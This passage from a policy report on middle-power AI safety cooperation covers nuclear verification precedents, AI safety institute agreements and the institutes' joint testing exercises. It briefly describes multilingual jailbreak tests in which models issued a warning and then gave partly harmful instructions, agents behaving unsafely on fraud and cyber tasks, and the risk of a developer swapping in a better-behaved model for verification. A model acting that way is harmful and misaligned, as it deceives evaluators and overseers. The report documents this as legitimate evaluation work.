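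When a safety researcher leaves Toronto for a university in London, Canada loses a supervisor, and the students who would have worked with them may go abroad too. If several researchers leave, Britain's gains do not make up for Canada's loss of people it paid to train. But a researcher who moves still publishes, can apply for public grants, and can lead the British half of a joint project with former colleagues in Toronto, so cooperation can still give Canada most of what it lost.

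A country loses more when a researcher moves to an American AI company. The company decides what the researcher may publish and which outside projects to allow. Some joint funding calls exclude companies, so a former academic may no longer be eligible. Returning to a public employer would mean a large pay cut, and the higher the researcher's salary, the less likely they are to return.

The best argument for safety researchers joining companies is that companies have the newest models. A researcher may prevent more harm by fixing a flaw inside a company than by describing it from a university, and people outside the United States benefit from that work too. This argument is strong for an individual choosing a job but weaker for a government, which also needs people outside a company who can check its claims. A few of the researchers who join companies will return with knowledge of frontier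 models that nobody could have gained at a university, so it would be a mistake to treat them as disloyal.

Losses to American companies are therefore the more serious problem for a middle power that wants its own AI safety capacity. Migration data measure these losses poorly because a researcher who leaves a British university for Google DeepMind's London office doesn't cross a border. Moves to the United States could keep falling while companies hire more and more safety researchers in London, Paris and Toronto.

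Exchange schemes can do little about company salaries, but they can make a public job more interesting and pay for part-time posts in two countries, so that a researcher who moves from Toronto to London still spends a day a week with students in Toronto. To compete with companies, public employers would also need to pay senior safety staff more than ordinary academic scales allow, and let them spend a year or two in industry with a guaranteed job to return to.

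## Verification research between pairs of states in the nuclear field

A middle power that keeps its AI safety researchers still can't give them access to the newest models, because foreign companies own most of them. Norwegian scientists faced a harder version of this problem in 2007, when they began working with Britain on how to verify that a nuclear-armed state has dismantled a warhead. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids Britain from helping other countries make nuclear weapons and forbids Norway from accepting such help. The Norwegians therefore had to design inspections for warheads whose workings they weren't allowed to study. They still did some useful research, though much less than Britain did with the United States over the same years.

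### The UK-Norway Initiative

At an NPT conference in 2005, Britain offered to work on verification with any interested country that had no nuclear weapons. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), a critical history of the British programme, suggests that the Labour government made the offer partly to have something to show sceptics in its own party while it kept its nuclear weapons. Norway accepted, and scientists from four Norwegian research bodies joined staff from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which looks after the country's warheads. They began with verifying the dismantling of a single warhead because they considered it the "easiest" task, according to slides by Hoibraten (2011).

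Much of the work concerned managed access, the plans and procedures a host uses to let inspectors into a sensitive site without revealing its secrets. To practise, the British and Norwegian teams invented a nuclear-armed country called Torland and a non-nuclear one called Luvania. In 2008 and 2009 they held exercises in Norway, with the Norwegians as the nuclear-armed hosts and the British as inspectors. In December 2010 they swapped roles and moved to part of an Atomic Weapons Establishment site that Britain does not use for dismantling warheads.

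The Norwegian inspectors had to learn how warheads would pass through a storage building, then plan how to seal the containers and where to use a radiation detector. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by the two countries for a later NPT conference, reports that the inspectors largely failed. The hosts withheld the building plans, described the building ambiguously and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors couldn't tell whether someone could remove material by another route, whether their seals would hold or whether the hosts could fake a detector reading. Fire and explosives rules also cut into their time and made it hard for them to talk to each other.

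The organisers had made failure more likely by telling the hosts to put security first and to help only when asked. The exercise was still probably the most instructive of the three. Norwegian participants told Plant that it was a turning point because they saw that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were real. The two governments concluded that improvised visits achieve little, since a nervous host will restrict them heavily. Both sides need to agree on procedures, and even on the meaning of technical terms, well before a visit.

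### The information barrier

The two countries also jointly built an information barrier, a device that measures plutonium, compares the result with a threshold both sides have agreed on, and shows only a pass or a fail. The measurement itself stays hidden because plutonium gives off gamma rays that reveal its mix of isotopes (variants of the same element), and a nuclear-armed state may regard the exact mix in its warheads as secret. The British-Norwegian device calculated the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. If the threshold were ten to one, for example, samples at twelve to one and sixteen to one would both pass, and the inspectors could not tell them apart.

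Early versions used substitute materials. In autumn 2012 the team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, present. They then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 against standard samples. By 2015 the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

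Measuring the plutonium was easier than making a device that both sides would trust. The host worries that the device secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a pass. The team built the device from ordinary commercial components and wrote its software in both a high-level programming language and assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to check. The project ended in 2016, when the researchers put the complete designs, code and performance data online. According to Plant, the device has not been central to later research.

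A pass also doesn't prove that an item is a warhead, since it could be just a lump of weapons-grade plutonium. Delegates from twelve non-nuclear states and the United States discussed this at a workshop in London in December 2011 and called it the initialization problem. Inspectors have to know that the item entering the process is what the host says it is, but secrecy limits how much they can check.

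British work with the United States gives some idea of what Norway could not do without access to classified weapons information. Britain and the United States can exchange such information under a 1958 agreement, which allows them to study highly sensitive questions in depth, according to the US Department of Energy (2017). In 2011 they rehearsed a full dismantlement in a working nuclear facility, using a realistic mock-up that contained real fissile material, while the Norwegian programme included nothing comparable.

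The modest results were due to a shortage of money as well as secrecy. Plant estimates that Britain spent £2 million to £3 million a year on all its arms control verification research, and puts this at less than 0.01 percent of spending on nuclear weapons. But the figures Plant cites, which include a weapons budget of over £40 billion for ten years, give about 0.06 percent. That is still very little for a government that had talked of becoming a "disarmament laboratory".

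### Sweden and the United States join

In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Their main early project was LETTERPRESS, a two-week exercise in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. Participants practised monitoring the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, using cases and containers from a retired British bomb. Governments could plausibly agree to this kind of monitoring much sooner than to letting foreigners watch them dismantle warheads. According to Plant, the exercise was the first time the United States had done verification research with non-nuclear states. A senior Swedish participant said they had learned more from it than in any other two weeks of their life.

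The larger partnership has been less open. The British and Norwegian governments published detailed accounts of their exercises, but the four partners had released no such report on LETTERPRESS when Plant was writing. The four had first promised a model verification protocol, a draft of the detailed rules a treaty would need, but by 2018 they offered only "model verification strategies". Plant suspects that Britain and the United States preferred the weaker wording. Norway and Sweden gained access to better facilities and more experienced colleagues, but had to accept the caution of two nuclear-armed governments.

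The partnership has continued. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, DSA (2024), describes a later exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where about 40 participants from the four countries studied how continuous monitoring of a site could show that nobody was secretly making or maintaining weapons there. Earlier exercises had concentrated on single inspections.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

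Argentina and Brazil each had nuclear facilities that the other could not inspect. In November 1990 they declared a common nuclear policy and began reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. A treaty in July 1991 created a permanent body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), to carry out the inspections.

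According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Argentina and Brazil had cooperated on nuclear matters for decades before they created ABACC, and their competition never became an arms race. ABACC is therefore better evidence that inspections can preserve fairly good relations than that they can repair bad ones, although people often describe it as a case of two rivals learning to trust each other.

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Its permanent secretariat has six people from each country, and its two most senior officials swap posts every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the agency calls them in for particular missions. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the agency used 55 of its 100 designated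 inspectors in 2024 for a total of 543 days of inspection, or about ten days each. AI safety institutes could borrow evaluators on similar terms instead of posting them abroad for years.

| ABACC in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of these, unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check facility designs | 39 | 22 |
| Days of inspection | 156 | 387 |

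Brazil's total of inspection days was higher in large part because inspectors had to be present almost continuously from April to September for the transfer of used fuel at the Angra 2 power station. ABACC carried out 119 inspections in the two countries in 2025, up from 112 the year before.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global body that checks civil nuclear programmes, takes its own measurements because other governments might suspect two neighbours of covering for each other. It does so under a four-party agreement that took effect in March 1994. According to a summary by the NTI, an American foundation that works on nuclear risks, ABACC and the IAEA should reach independent conclusions but avoid duplicating work. They share cameras and other equipment. ABACC's secretary, Marzo (2025), counts more than 3,500 inspections since they began, over 350 of them unannounced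 and most in partnership with the IAEA.

ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments. A clean record can't show how likely inspectors would be to catch a violation, but the IAEA's separate checks make the finding more credible.

ABACC has also developed a sampling method that other countries can use. Enrichment plants process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which inspectors have to sample. ABACC's method captures the gas in alumina pellets, and ABACC had published on it internationally by 2007. Laboratories in five countries and the IAEA helped to validate it, but inspectors did not use it routinely until 2024. That 17-year wait is reasonable for a chemical method that will work for decades, but it would be far too long for an AI test.

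### How well the comparison with AI holds

A company could use something like an information barrier to prove a fact about a model without handing over its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. For example, to show that its public model is the one evaluators tested, the company could have a program calculate a short code from each set of weights and report only whether the codes match. A match would not show whether the model is safe. A program that gives the model a thousand secret harmful requests and reports only whether it refused at least 990 would be closer to the plutonium test.

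The company and the evaluator would have the same worries as the British and Norwegian teams. The company would want to be sure that the program leaked nothing else, and the evaluator would want to know that it was running on the real model rather than a better-behaved substitute. This second worry is the initialization problem again, and it may be harder to solve for software because a copy is easy to prepare.

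Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with preparation, the main foreseeable problems in monitoring the chips AI companies use would be ones that states managed in nuclear arms control, and that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those states accepted there. This depends on someone developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. The argument also covers only AI development that needs a lot of computing in data centres.

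In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better monitoring will make agreement easier. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly to someone who combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected side then shares less, so the other side is less certain and demands more access. Daley's example is an agreement between the United States and China. The problem would be milder between Canada and Britain, though their companies might still object to revealing commercial secrets.

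The most serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as AMC Insights (2026) recounts. A model, however, can be sent out of a building over a network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the general point that copying weights faces no physical limits like those on the spread of fissile material. Inspectors might confirm that the copy in front of them has a certain property, but they couldn't confirm that a company had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few monitored places that are secure even against the developer's own staff. That would help, but few developers would welcome it.

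Britain owned warheads and could decide what to show Norway. If Canada and South Korea worked together on frontier models, both would be in Norway's position, because a private company would own the models and decide what to show them. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful for monitoring chips, which many middle powers have on their own territory, and for designing tests that a company might later agree to run.

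### Verification research without a frontier model

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political prospects of an international agreement on AI can depend on whether governments can verify it. Countries without frontier models can do much of the research because they can use stand-ins for those models, as Britain and Norway used stand-ins in their nuclear research. A Canadian team could secretly modify an open-weight model and treat its weights as classified, while a Korean team tried to establish some agreed fact about it. The Canadians would cheat in some rounds, and the teams would then swap roles. The exercise would need only modest computing power and no company's permission.

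*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that joint design also makes countries more likely to trust and use a verification method, though work on hardware could expose sensitive knowledge. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar case for pooling work on proofs that software meets its specification. It names Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and France's CompCert, a verified compiler, as sources of relevant expertise.

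Very few people work on AI verification. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full time, in fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending so far is below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops such technology, and discloses that it would benefit from more public money. But even if there were 45 engineers, three times the estimate, two governments that paid for ten more would enlarge the field by more than a fifth. Milton wants the UK AI Security Institute to start a verification team and host joint experiments with other governments, using British data centres as test sites.

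If Milton's count of projects is roughly right, few can be joint projects between middle powers. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, and the summary in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers evaluation, possible staff exchanges and technical standards but does not mention verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day event in Sweden in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students worked with arms control data, partly to draw lessons for AI. It was an academic event rather than a government programme, but it included people who know how inspections work.

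Governments can start verification research before a treaty exists. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. AI researchers don't have two decades, and Daley recommends short rounds of testing that participants can revise as they go. Britain and Canada already plan to explore coordinated evaluations, and the first could be a role-play on an open-weight model.

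## Agreements between national AI safety institutes

Britain and Canada can plan evaluations together because each has an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and does or funds research on its risks. Their cooperation follows the memorandum of understanding that the British and American institutes signed on 1 April 2024. Later agreements repeat much of that memorandum, including shared testing methods, joint research and often staff exchanges, and are equally vague about who will pay.

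### The American-British memorandum

According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned joint technical research, said they would "explore" personnel exchanges, and agreed to share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. Contracts limit this sharing because an institute that tests a company's unreleased model normally has to keep what it learns confidential, even from a friendly government.

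The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists shared model access and "expert talent transfers" as parts of the deal. The official summary of the memorandum does not mention model access and describes exchanges of experts only as something to explore. The summary is the better guide, since press officers have an incentive to overstate what a memorandum contains.

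In October and November 2024 the two institutes ran the joint test they had promised, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, with Singapore as a third partner. This was the one promise that outsiders could easily check, and the institutes kept it within eight months. Neither government seems to have published how many people, if any, have moved between the institutes.

The memorandum gave Britain little protection when American policy changed. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, but had reversed that decision by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

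Both governments had also promised to seek similar partnerships elsewhere. According to the Atlantic Council, the United States and the European Union agreed in the same month that the US institute and the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI body, would develop evaluation tools together. Britain later reached agreements with several middle powers.

### What middle powers have promised each other

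The table compares eight agreements between middle powers, including both versions of the one between Britain and Canada. All eight provide for some exchange of information. The terms listed for five agreements come from official summaries or announcements, so their signed texts may include terms the table marks "not stated".

| Agreement | Joint research and testing | Staff | Computing power | Money and legal force |
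|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Canada, May 2024 | Share testing expertise and choose research topics | Measures to "facilitate" exchanges and secondments | Share resources, including British priority access | Not stated |
| Britain and Singapore, November 2024 | Joint research and testing frameworks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Singapore and the EU, November 2024 | Joint tests of general-purpose models, plus tools and research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
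| Australia and Canada, early 2026 | Joint work on testing, safeguards and AI-generated content | "Facilitate exchanges of talent" | Not stated | Each side pays its own costs; not legally binding |
| Britain and Australia, May 2026 | Joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks | "Open the door" to exchanges | Not stated | Not stated |
| Canada and South Korea, July 2026 | Explore joint testing tools and methods | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
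| Britain and Canada, October 2026 | Explore coordinated evaluations | Explore exchanges | Not stated | Not stated |
| Britain and Norway, November 2026 | Share good practice in testing | Not stated | Explore commercial hosting and new hardware | Depends on available resources; no legal obligations |

The Australian-Canadian agreement is the easiest to judge because its full text is public, in the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). It does not authorise the two departments to share classified information. Anything else they share is confidential, with exceptions such as material that is already public. A Canadian team could therefore send its Australian colleagues a new test for fraud by AI agents, but not the results of a classified evaluation of a model's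 knowledge of pathogens. The 2026 renewal of the agreement between Britain and Canada goes further by providing for sensitive reporting through the intelligence channels they already share.

Australia and Canada also set themselves deadlines, which is rare in such texts. They had 30 days to name the responsible officials and 180 days to write a joint workplan. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the memorandum on 5 March 2026, so if it was in force by then, the workplan was due by the start of September. Neither government seems to have published one. The agreement's prospects are still better than average, because successful agreements in Boekholt's study rested on shared research interests, and Australia and Canada have at least one. The department says they had already led work on AI-generated content in the institutes' international network.

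Singapore's two agreements put more weight on testing. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes an arrangement for the two sides to assess the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose models together. This is the most concrete research clause in the table. Both sides have since taken part in tests with other institutes, but they don't seem to have published a test done by just the two of them. Singapore's agreement with Britain, signed on 6 November 2024, provides for frameworks on information sharing and intellectual property, according to the ministry's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024). Australia and Canada left intellectual property to later contracts.

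Canada's memorandum with South Korea commits the institutes to less. They will exchange information, consult regularly and "explore opportunities" to develop testing tools, according to the Canadian government's announcement, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (PR Newswire, 2026). The lack of published results is unsurprising because the memorandum is only five months old.

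### Secondments and computing power between Britain and Canada

The clearest change over time is in the commitments between Britain and Canada. In May 2024 they agreed to put measures in place for "professional exchanges and secondments" and to share computing resources. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the British institute would share its priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, a publicly funded computing facility, with the Canadian institute for joint research. The ministers also planned to work towards a fuller memorandum.

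The UK and Canada renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was in London. The announcement expanded it to include regular exchanges on evaluation methods and work on security standards, but did not mention shared computing power. After 29 months, the two governments had also gone from arranging secondments to what the Cabinet Office called "exploring staff exchanges".

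The simplest explanation is that few or no secondments took place. If several Canadians had spent productive months in London, the ministers would probably have mentioned it. The institutes may instead have kept a small exchange quiet for security reasons, or officials may have preferred looser wording after finding out how hard visas and clearances are to arrange. Neither government seems to have said how many postings there were or published a joint paper that it credits to the 2024 partnership.

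The missing computing clause may be the greater loss. A host that shares a large computer gives up processor time, which is easy to measure in hours. A researcher in Montreal can also use a British computer without a visa. If Britain and Canada did share computing power between 2024 and 2026, the number of hours used would be better evidence of cooperation than anything in the renewal.

The Australian agreement is also vague about staff exchanges. The UK government's press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, mentions them, but the Australian department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists only information sharing, joint research and support for the network. Australia was still setting up its institute when ministers signed the agreement in Canberra on 25 May 2026, so it had few people to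 send.

None of the eight agreements has a published budget for joint work between institutes. Australia and Canada state that their memorandum creates no expectation of extra spending. The agreements resemble the old science treaties in this respect. Money for joint research has come through a separate British-led programme, the Alignment Project, to which Canada and Australia contribute.

Where governments have published the legal terms, they are equally light. Australia and Canada will settle disputes by talking, and either can leave with six months' notice. The 1994 science treaty between Britain and Japan has the same notice period, but Australia and Canada have no obligations to each other in the meantime. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), signed on 12 November 2026, links the British institute with AI Norway but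 creates no legal rights or obligations. Its plans for computing hardware concern commercial hosting and public workloads rather than safety research.

### Britain and the agreements without it

Britain's first partnership of this kind was with a research organisation, France's Inria, rather than another safety institute. The British institute announced it in February 2024, a few weeks before the American memorandum. £800,000 for British-French research was announced alongside it, but that money was for joint bids to programmes such as the EU's Horizon Europe, according to the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association*. In its own notice, *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration*, the British institute said little more than that the two would advance AI safety research. Neither side seems to have published a joint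 paper or a budget under the partnership's name.

Counting Inria and Norway, these agreements link ten pairs of partners. Britain belongs to six pairs, Canada to three, and Singapore, Australia, the United States and the EU to two each. The four pairs without Britain are the United States and the EU, Singapore and the EU, Australia and Canada, and Canada and South Korea. Britain is the hub, but less so than it was, since two of the four pairs dating from 2026 do not include it.

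Several countries with strong AI research have few, if any, agreements with other countries' AI safety institutes. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists an October 2025 memorandum of cooperation with the American company Anthropic, but none with another country's institute. The institute does exchange views and training with many foreign bodies, so the lack of a memorandum may matter little. Germany and India do not seem to have announced any such agreement.

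Some related deals are easy to confuse with agreements between institutes. The digital memorandum that South Korea and Singapore signed in November 2025 is between the two governments and covers digital cooperation in general. *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that the standards bodies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed a pact in June 2026 to gain more influence over international AI rules. Standards agencies don't test models themselves, though their standards may eventually affect how the institutes do.

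South Korea's institute also signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026. The two plan to exchange technical information for an assessment framework suited to the Korean language and society, according to The Korea Times (2026). OpenAI already had agreements with the institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan.

### Staff and budgets

Britain has so many partners partly because its institute has the most staff. In March 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute put its own staff at about 30 (including part-timers), the American institute's and the EU AI Office's at about 60 each, and the British institute's at about 200, more than the other three combined. The figures for the other institutes are second-hand and may not count the same kinds of job, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*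 (2025) calls the British institute the only well-resourced one.

Budgets are harder to compare. Britain gave its institute £100 million, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, but this was initial funding rather than an annual budget. Other institutes' spending is hard to separate from that of the larger organisations they belong to. Japan's secretariat, for example, is part of a government information technology agency, and Singapore's institute is a university research centre. Japan's institute also reports that civil service terms make recruiting difficult and that its partner organisations have different rules for handling information.

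These differences make an equal exchange of staff difficult. If each side sent two people abroad, the Japanese institute would lose about 7 percent of its staff and the British one 1 percent. If an active partnership took two full-time people on each side, an institute with nine partners would need 18 people, which is 9 percent of the British staff but 60 percent of the Japanese. Small institutes therefore have a strong reason to work in a group.

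### The International Network

Ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 to create the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined after the summit. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but are not members in their own right. India has an institute but is not a member.

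The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. At a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, some members blocked a proposal to rename it, after Britain and the United States had renamed their own institutes, according to *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo that Britain would take over leadership of the network from the United States after November. In December, in San Diego, the members agreed on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

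The change reflected a narrower focus. The founding governments had wanted the network to share information about models' risks and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", but its published work is mostly about how to run evaluations well. Ten governments with different politics can agree on this narrower task, which has probably helped to keep the United States in the network.

### Three joint tests

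The network has published three joint testing exercises, all designed to improve testing methods rather than to rate models. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. Technical staff met weekly to compare results. The table shows scores in percent from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

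| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores should have been nearly identical, but Singapore's was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted final answers differently and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After they corrected this, all three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

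The reading scores differed instead because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. Singapore also gave it four worked examples, and Britain gave it none. No team had made a mistake, yet the American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Two governments that compared only their headline results could easily have thought they had tested different models. The benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about safety, but they did expose this problem.

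The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts in the other nine languages. Singapore ran the models in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

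A third language model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then checked its grades. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay, Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning but then gave partly harmful instructions. An automatic grader could mistake that warning for a refusal, which is one reason Vij and colleagues still want people to check the results.

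The second exercise had clear weaknesses. Most results came from a single run, few people checked each language, and literal translation left English names in non-English sentences. The finding that safeguards are weaker outside English is plausible and agrees with earlier work, but the measured gaps between languages are not reliable enough to rank them.

The third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. In the best combinations of model and risk, agents behaved safely about 60 to 70 percent of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The corresponding figure for chat answers in the earlier exercise was about 99 percent.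 The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The language models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. The fraud strand therefore still needed people who could read each step an agent took in Korean or Farsi.

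In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on standard hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Doubling an agent's text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test software on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low, and an institute that published them without reading the transcripts could have underestimated the risk.

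### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Joining an exercise does not make every institute equally capable. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each member's documented role in all three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya moved from checking answers in the second exercise to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. Adan and colleagues argue that a country can contribute a lot to an evaluation without gaining any control over its methods or the computers it depends on.

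This evidence comes from published reports, so it can't show whether Kenya could have run the tests if asked. The countries also shared the work somewhat more widely than a division between leaders and helpers suggests, since France and South Korea ran variations in the fraud strand and Australia did so in the cybersecurity strand. But the concern is fair, because an institute learns the most from running a test that goes wrong and finding out why. Singapore's team probably learned more from its faulty mathematics score than it would have from a correct one.

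The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the third. No fourth exercise seems to have followed in the sixteen months to November 2026. The network has instead published guidance, releasing a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that members agreed an evaluation should have a clear purpose. Agreement on such a point suggests that the common ground was still basic.

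A fuller guide followed when the members met in Seoul in July. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and debug a test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The joint tests had exposed these problems, so the exercises contributed to guidance that outside evaluators can use. The institutes in Singapore, Canada and France also separately published papers on related questions. AI agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the network would learn more from another joint test than from a second guide.

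### What ten institutes can do that two can't

The network's first advantage over a pair of institutes is that its members speak more languages. Canada and South Korea could test a model thoroughly in English, French and Korean, but they would have to hire help for Kiswahili or Malay. In the network, members supply native speakers from their own staff or research partners, and one institute writes the instructions for everyone.

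More teams also make errors easier to find. If two institutes get 90 and 96 percent on the same test, neither knows which has the faulty software. If a third gets 95, the institute that got 90 has a good reason to check its code. This works only if each team runs the model itself, which most members did not do in the second exercise.

A country can also take part before it has an institute. Researchers from Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, contributed to the 2025 tests, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia was therefore working with British evaluators on cybersecurity tests about ten months before the two countries signed their memorandum.

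The network is weaker when trust or speed matters. Its ten members, some of which have no intelligence ties to one another, are unlikely to exchange unpublished ways of defeating a model's safeguards. They also took five months to agree on a new name after the first proposal failed. Two institutes can start a test as soon as both are ready, and can exchange findings that neither would share with the rest of the network.

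A pair can also divide the work more fairly. Australia and Canada could use the network's public test tools and an open-weight model, with one institute designing a test and the other running it, then swap roles in the next round. Both would then practise the part of the work that Kenya has so far missed. They could schedule this in the joint workplan they have already promised each other.

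## The Alignment Project and its Canadian and Australian money

The Alignment Project is the closest thing national AI safety institutes have to a shared fund. The UK AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 to fund alignment research, and other governments, companies and charities contribute to it. According to the Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project must help either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

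### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks to send a short expression of interest. The British institute's own researchers read these and were scheduled eight days to do so. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

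Each shortlisted team then worked for about three weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who advised on methods, risks and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors did not sit on the panel because they might argue for projects they had helped to write.

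The board chose 60 projects in eight countries, a success rate of at most 7.5 percent, compared with 25 percent in the French-German-Japanese call. Teams that reached the shortlist had a 59 percent chance of being chosen. The short first form reduced the work for rejected teams, since about 700 teams never had to write a full proposal.

Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average grant of about £450,000, within a normal range of £50,000 to £1 million. The true average may be lower. In November 2025 Geoffrey Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. The original £15 million plus that shortfall would have averaged roughly £300,000 per project. Either the 60 winners had unusually large budgets or the £27 million includes something besides grants, such as computing credits.

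The funding gap probably also explains a delay. The AI Security Institute had told applicants to expect decisions between 5 and 19 November, but Irving was still looking for donors on 27 November. The British government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, less than seven months after the launch. This was still slightly faster than the Canada-UK call of 2019.

### Who paid

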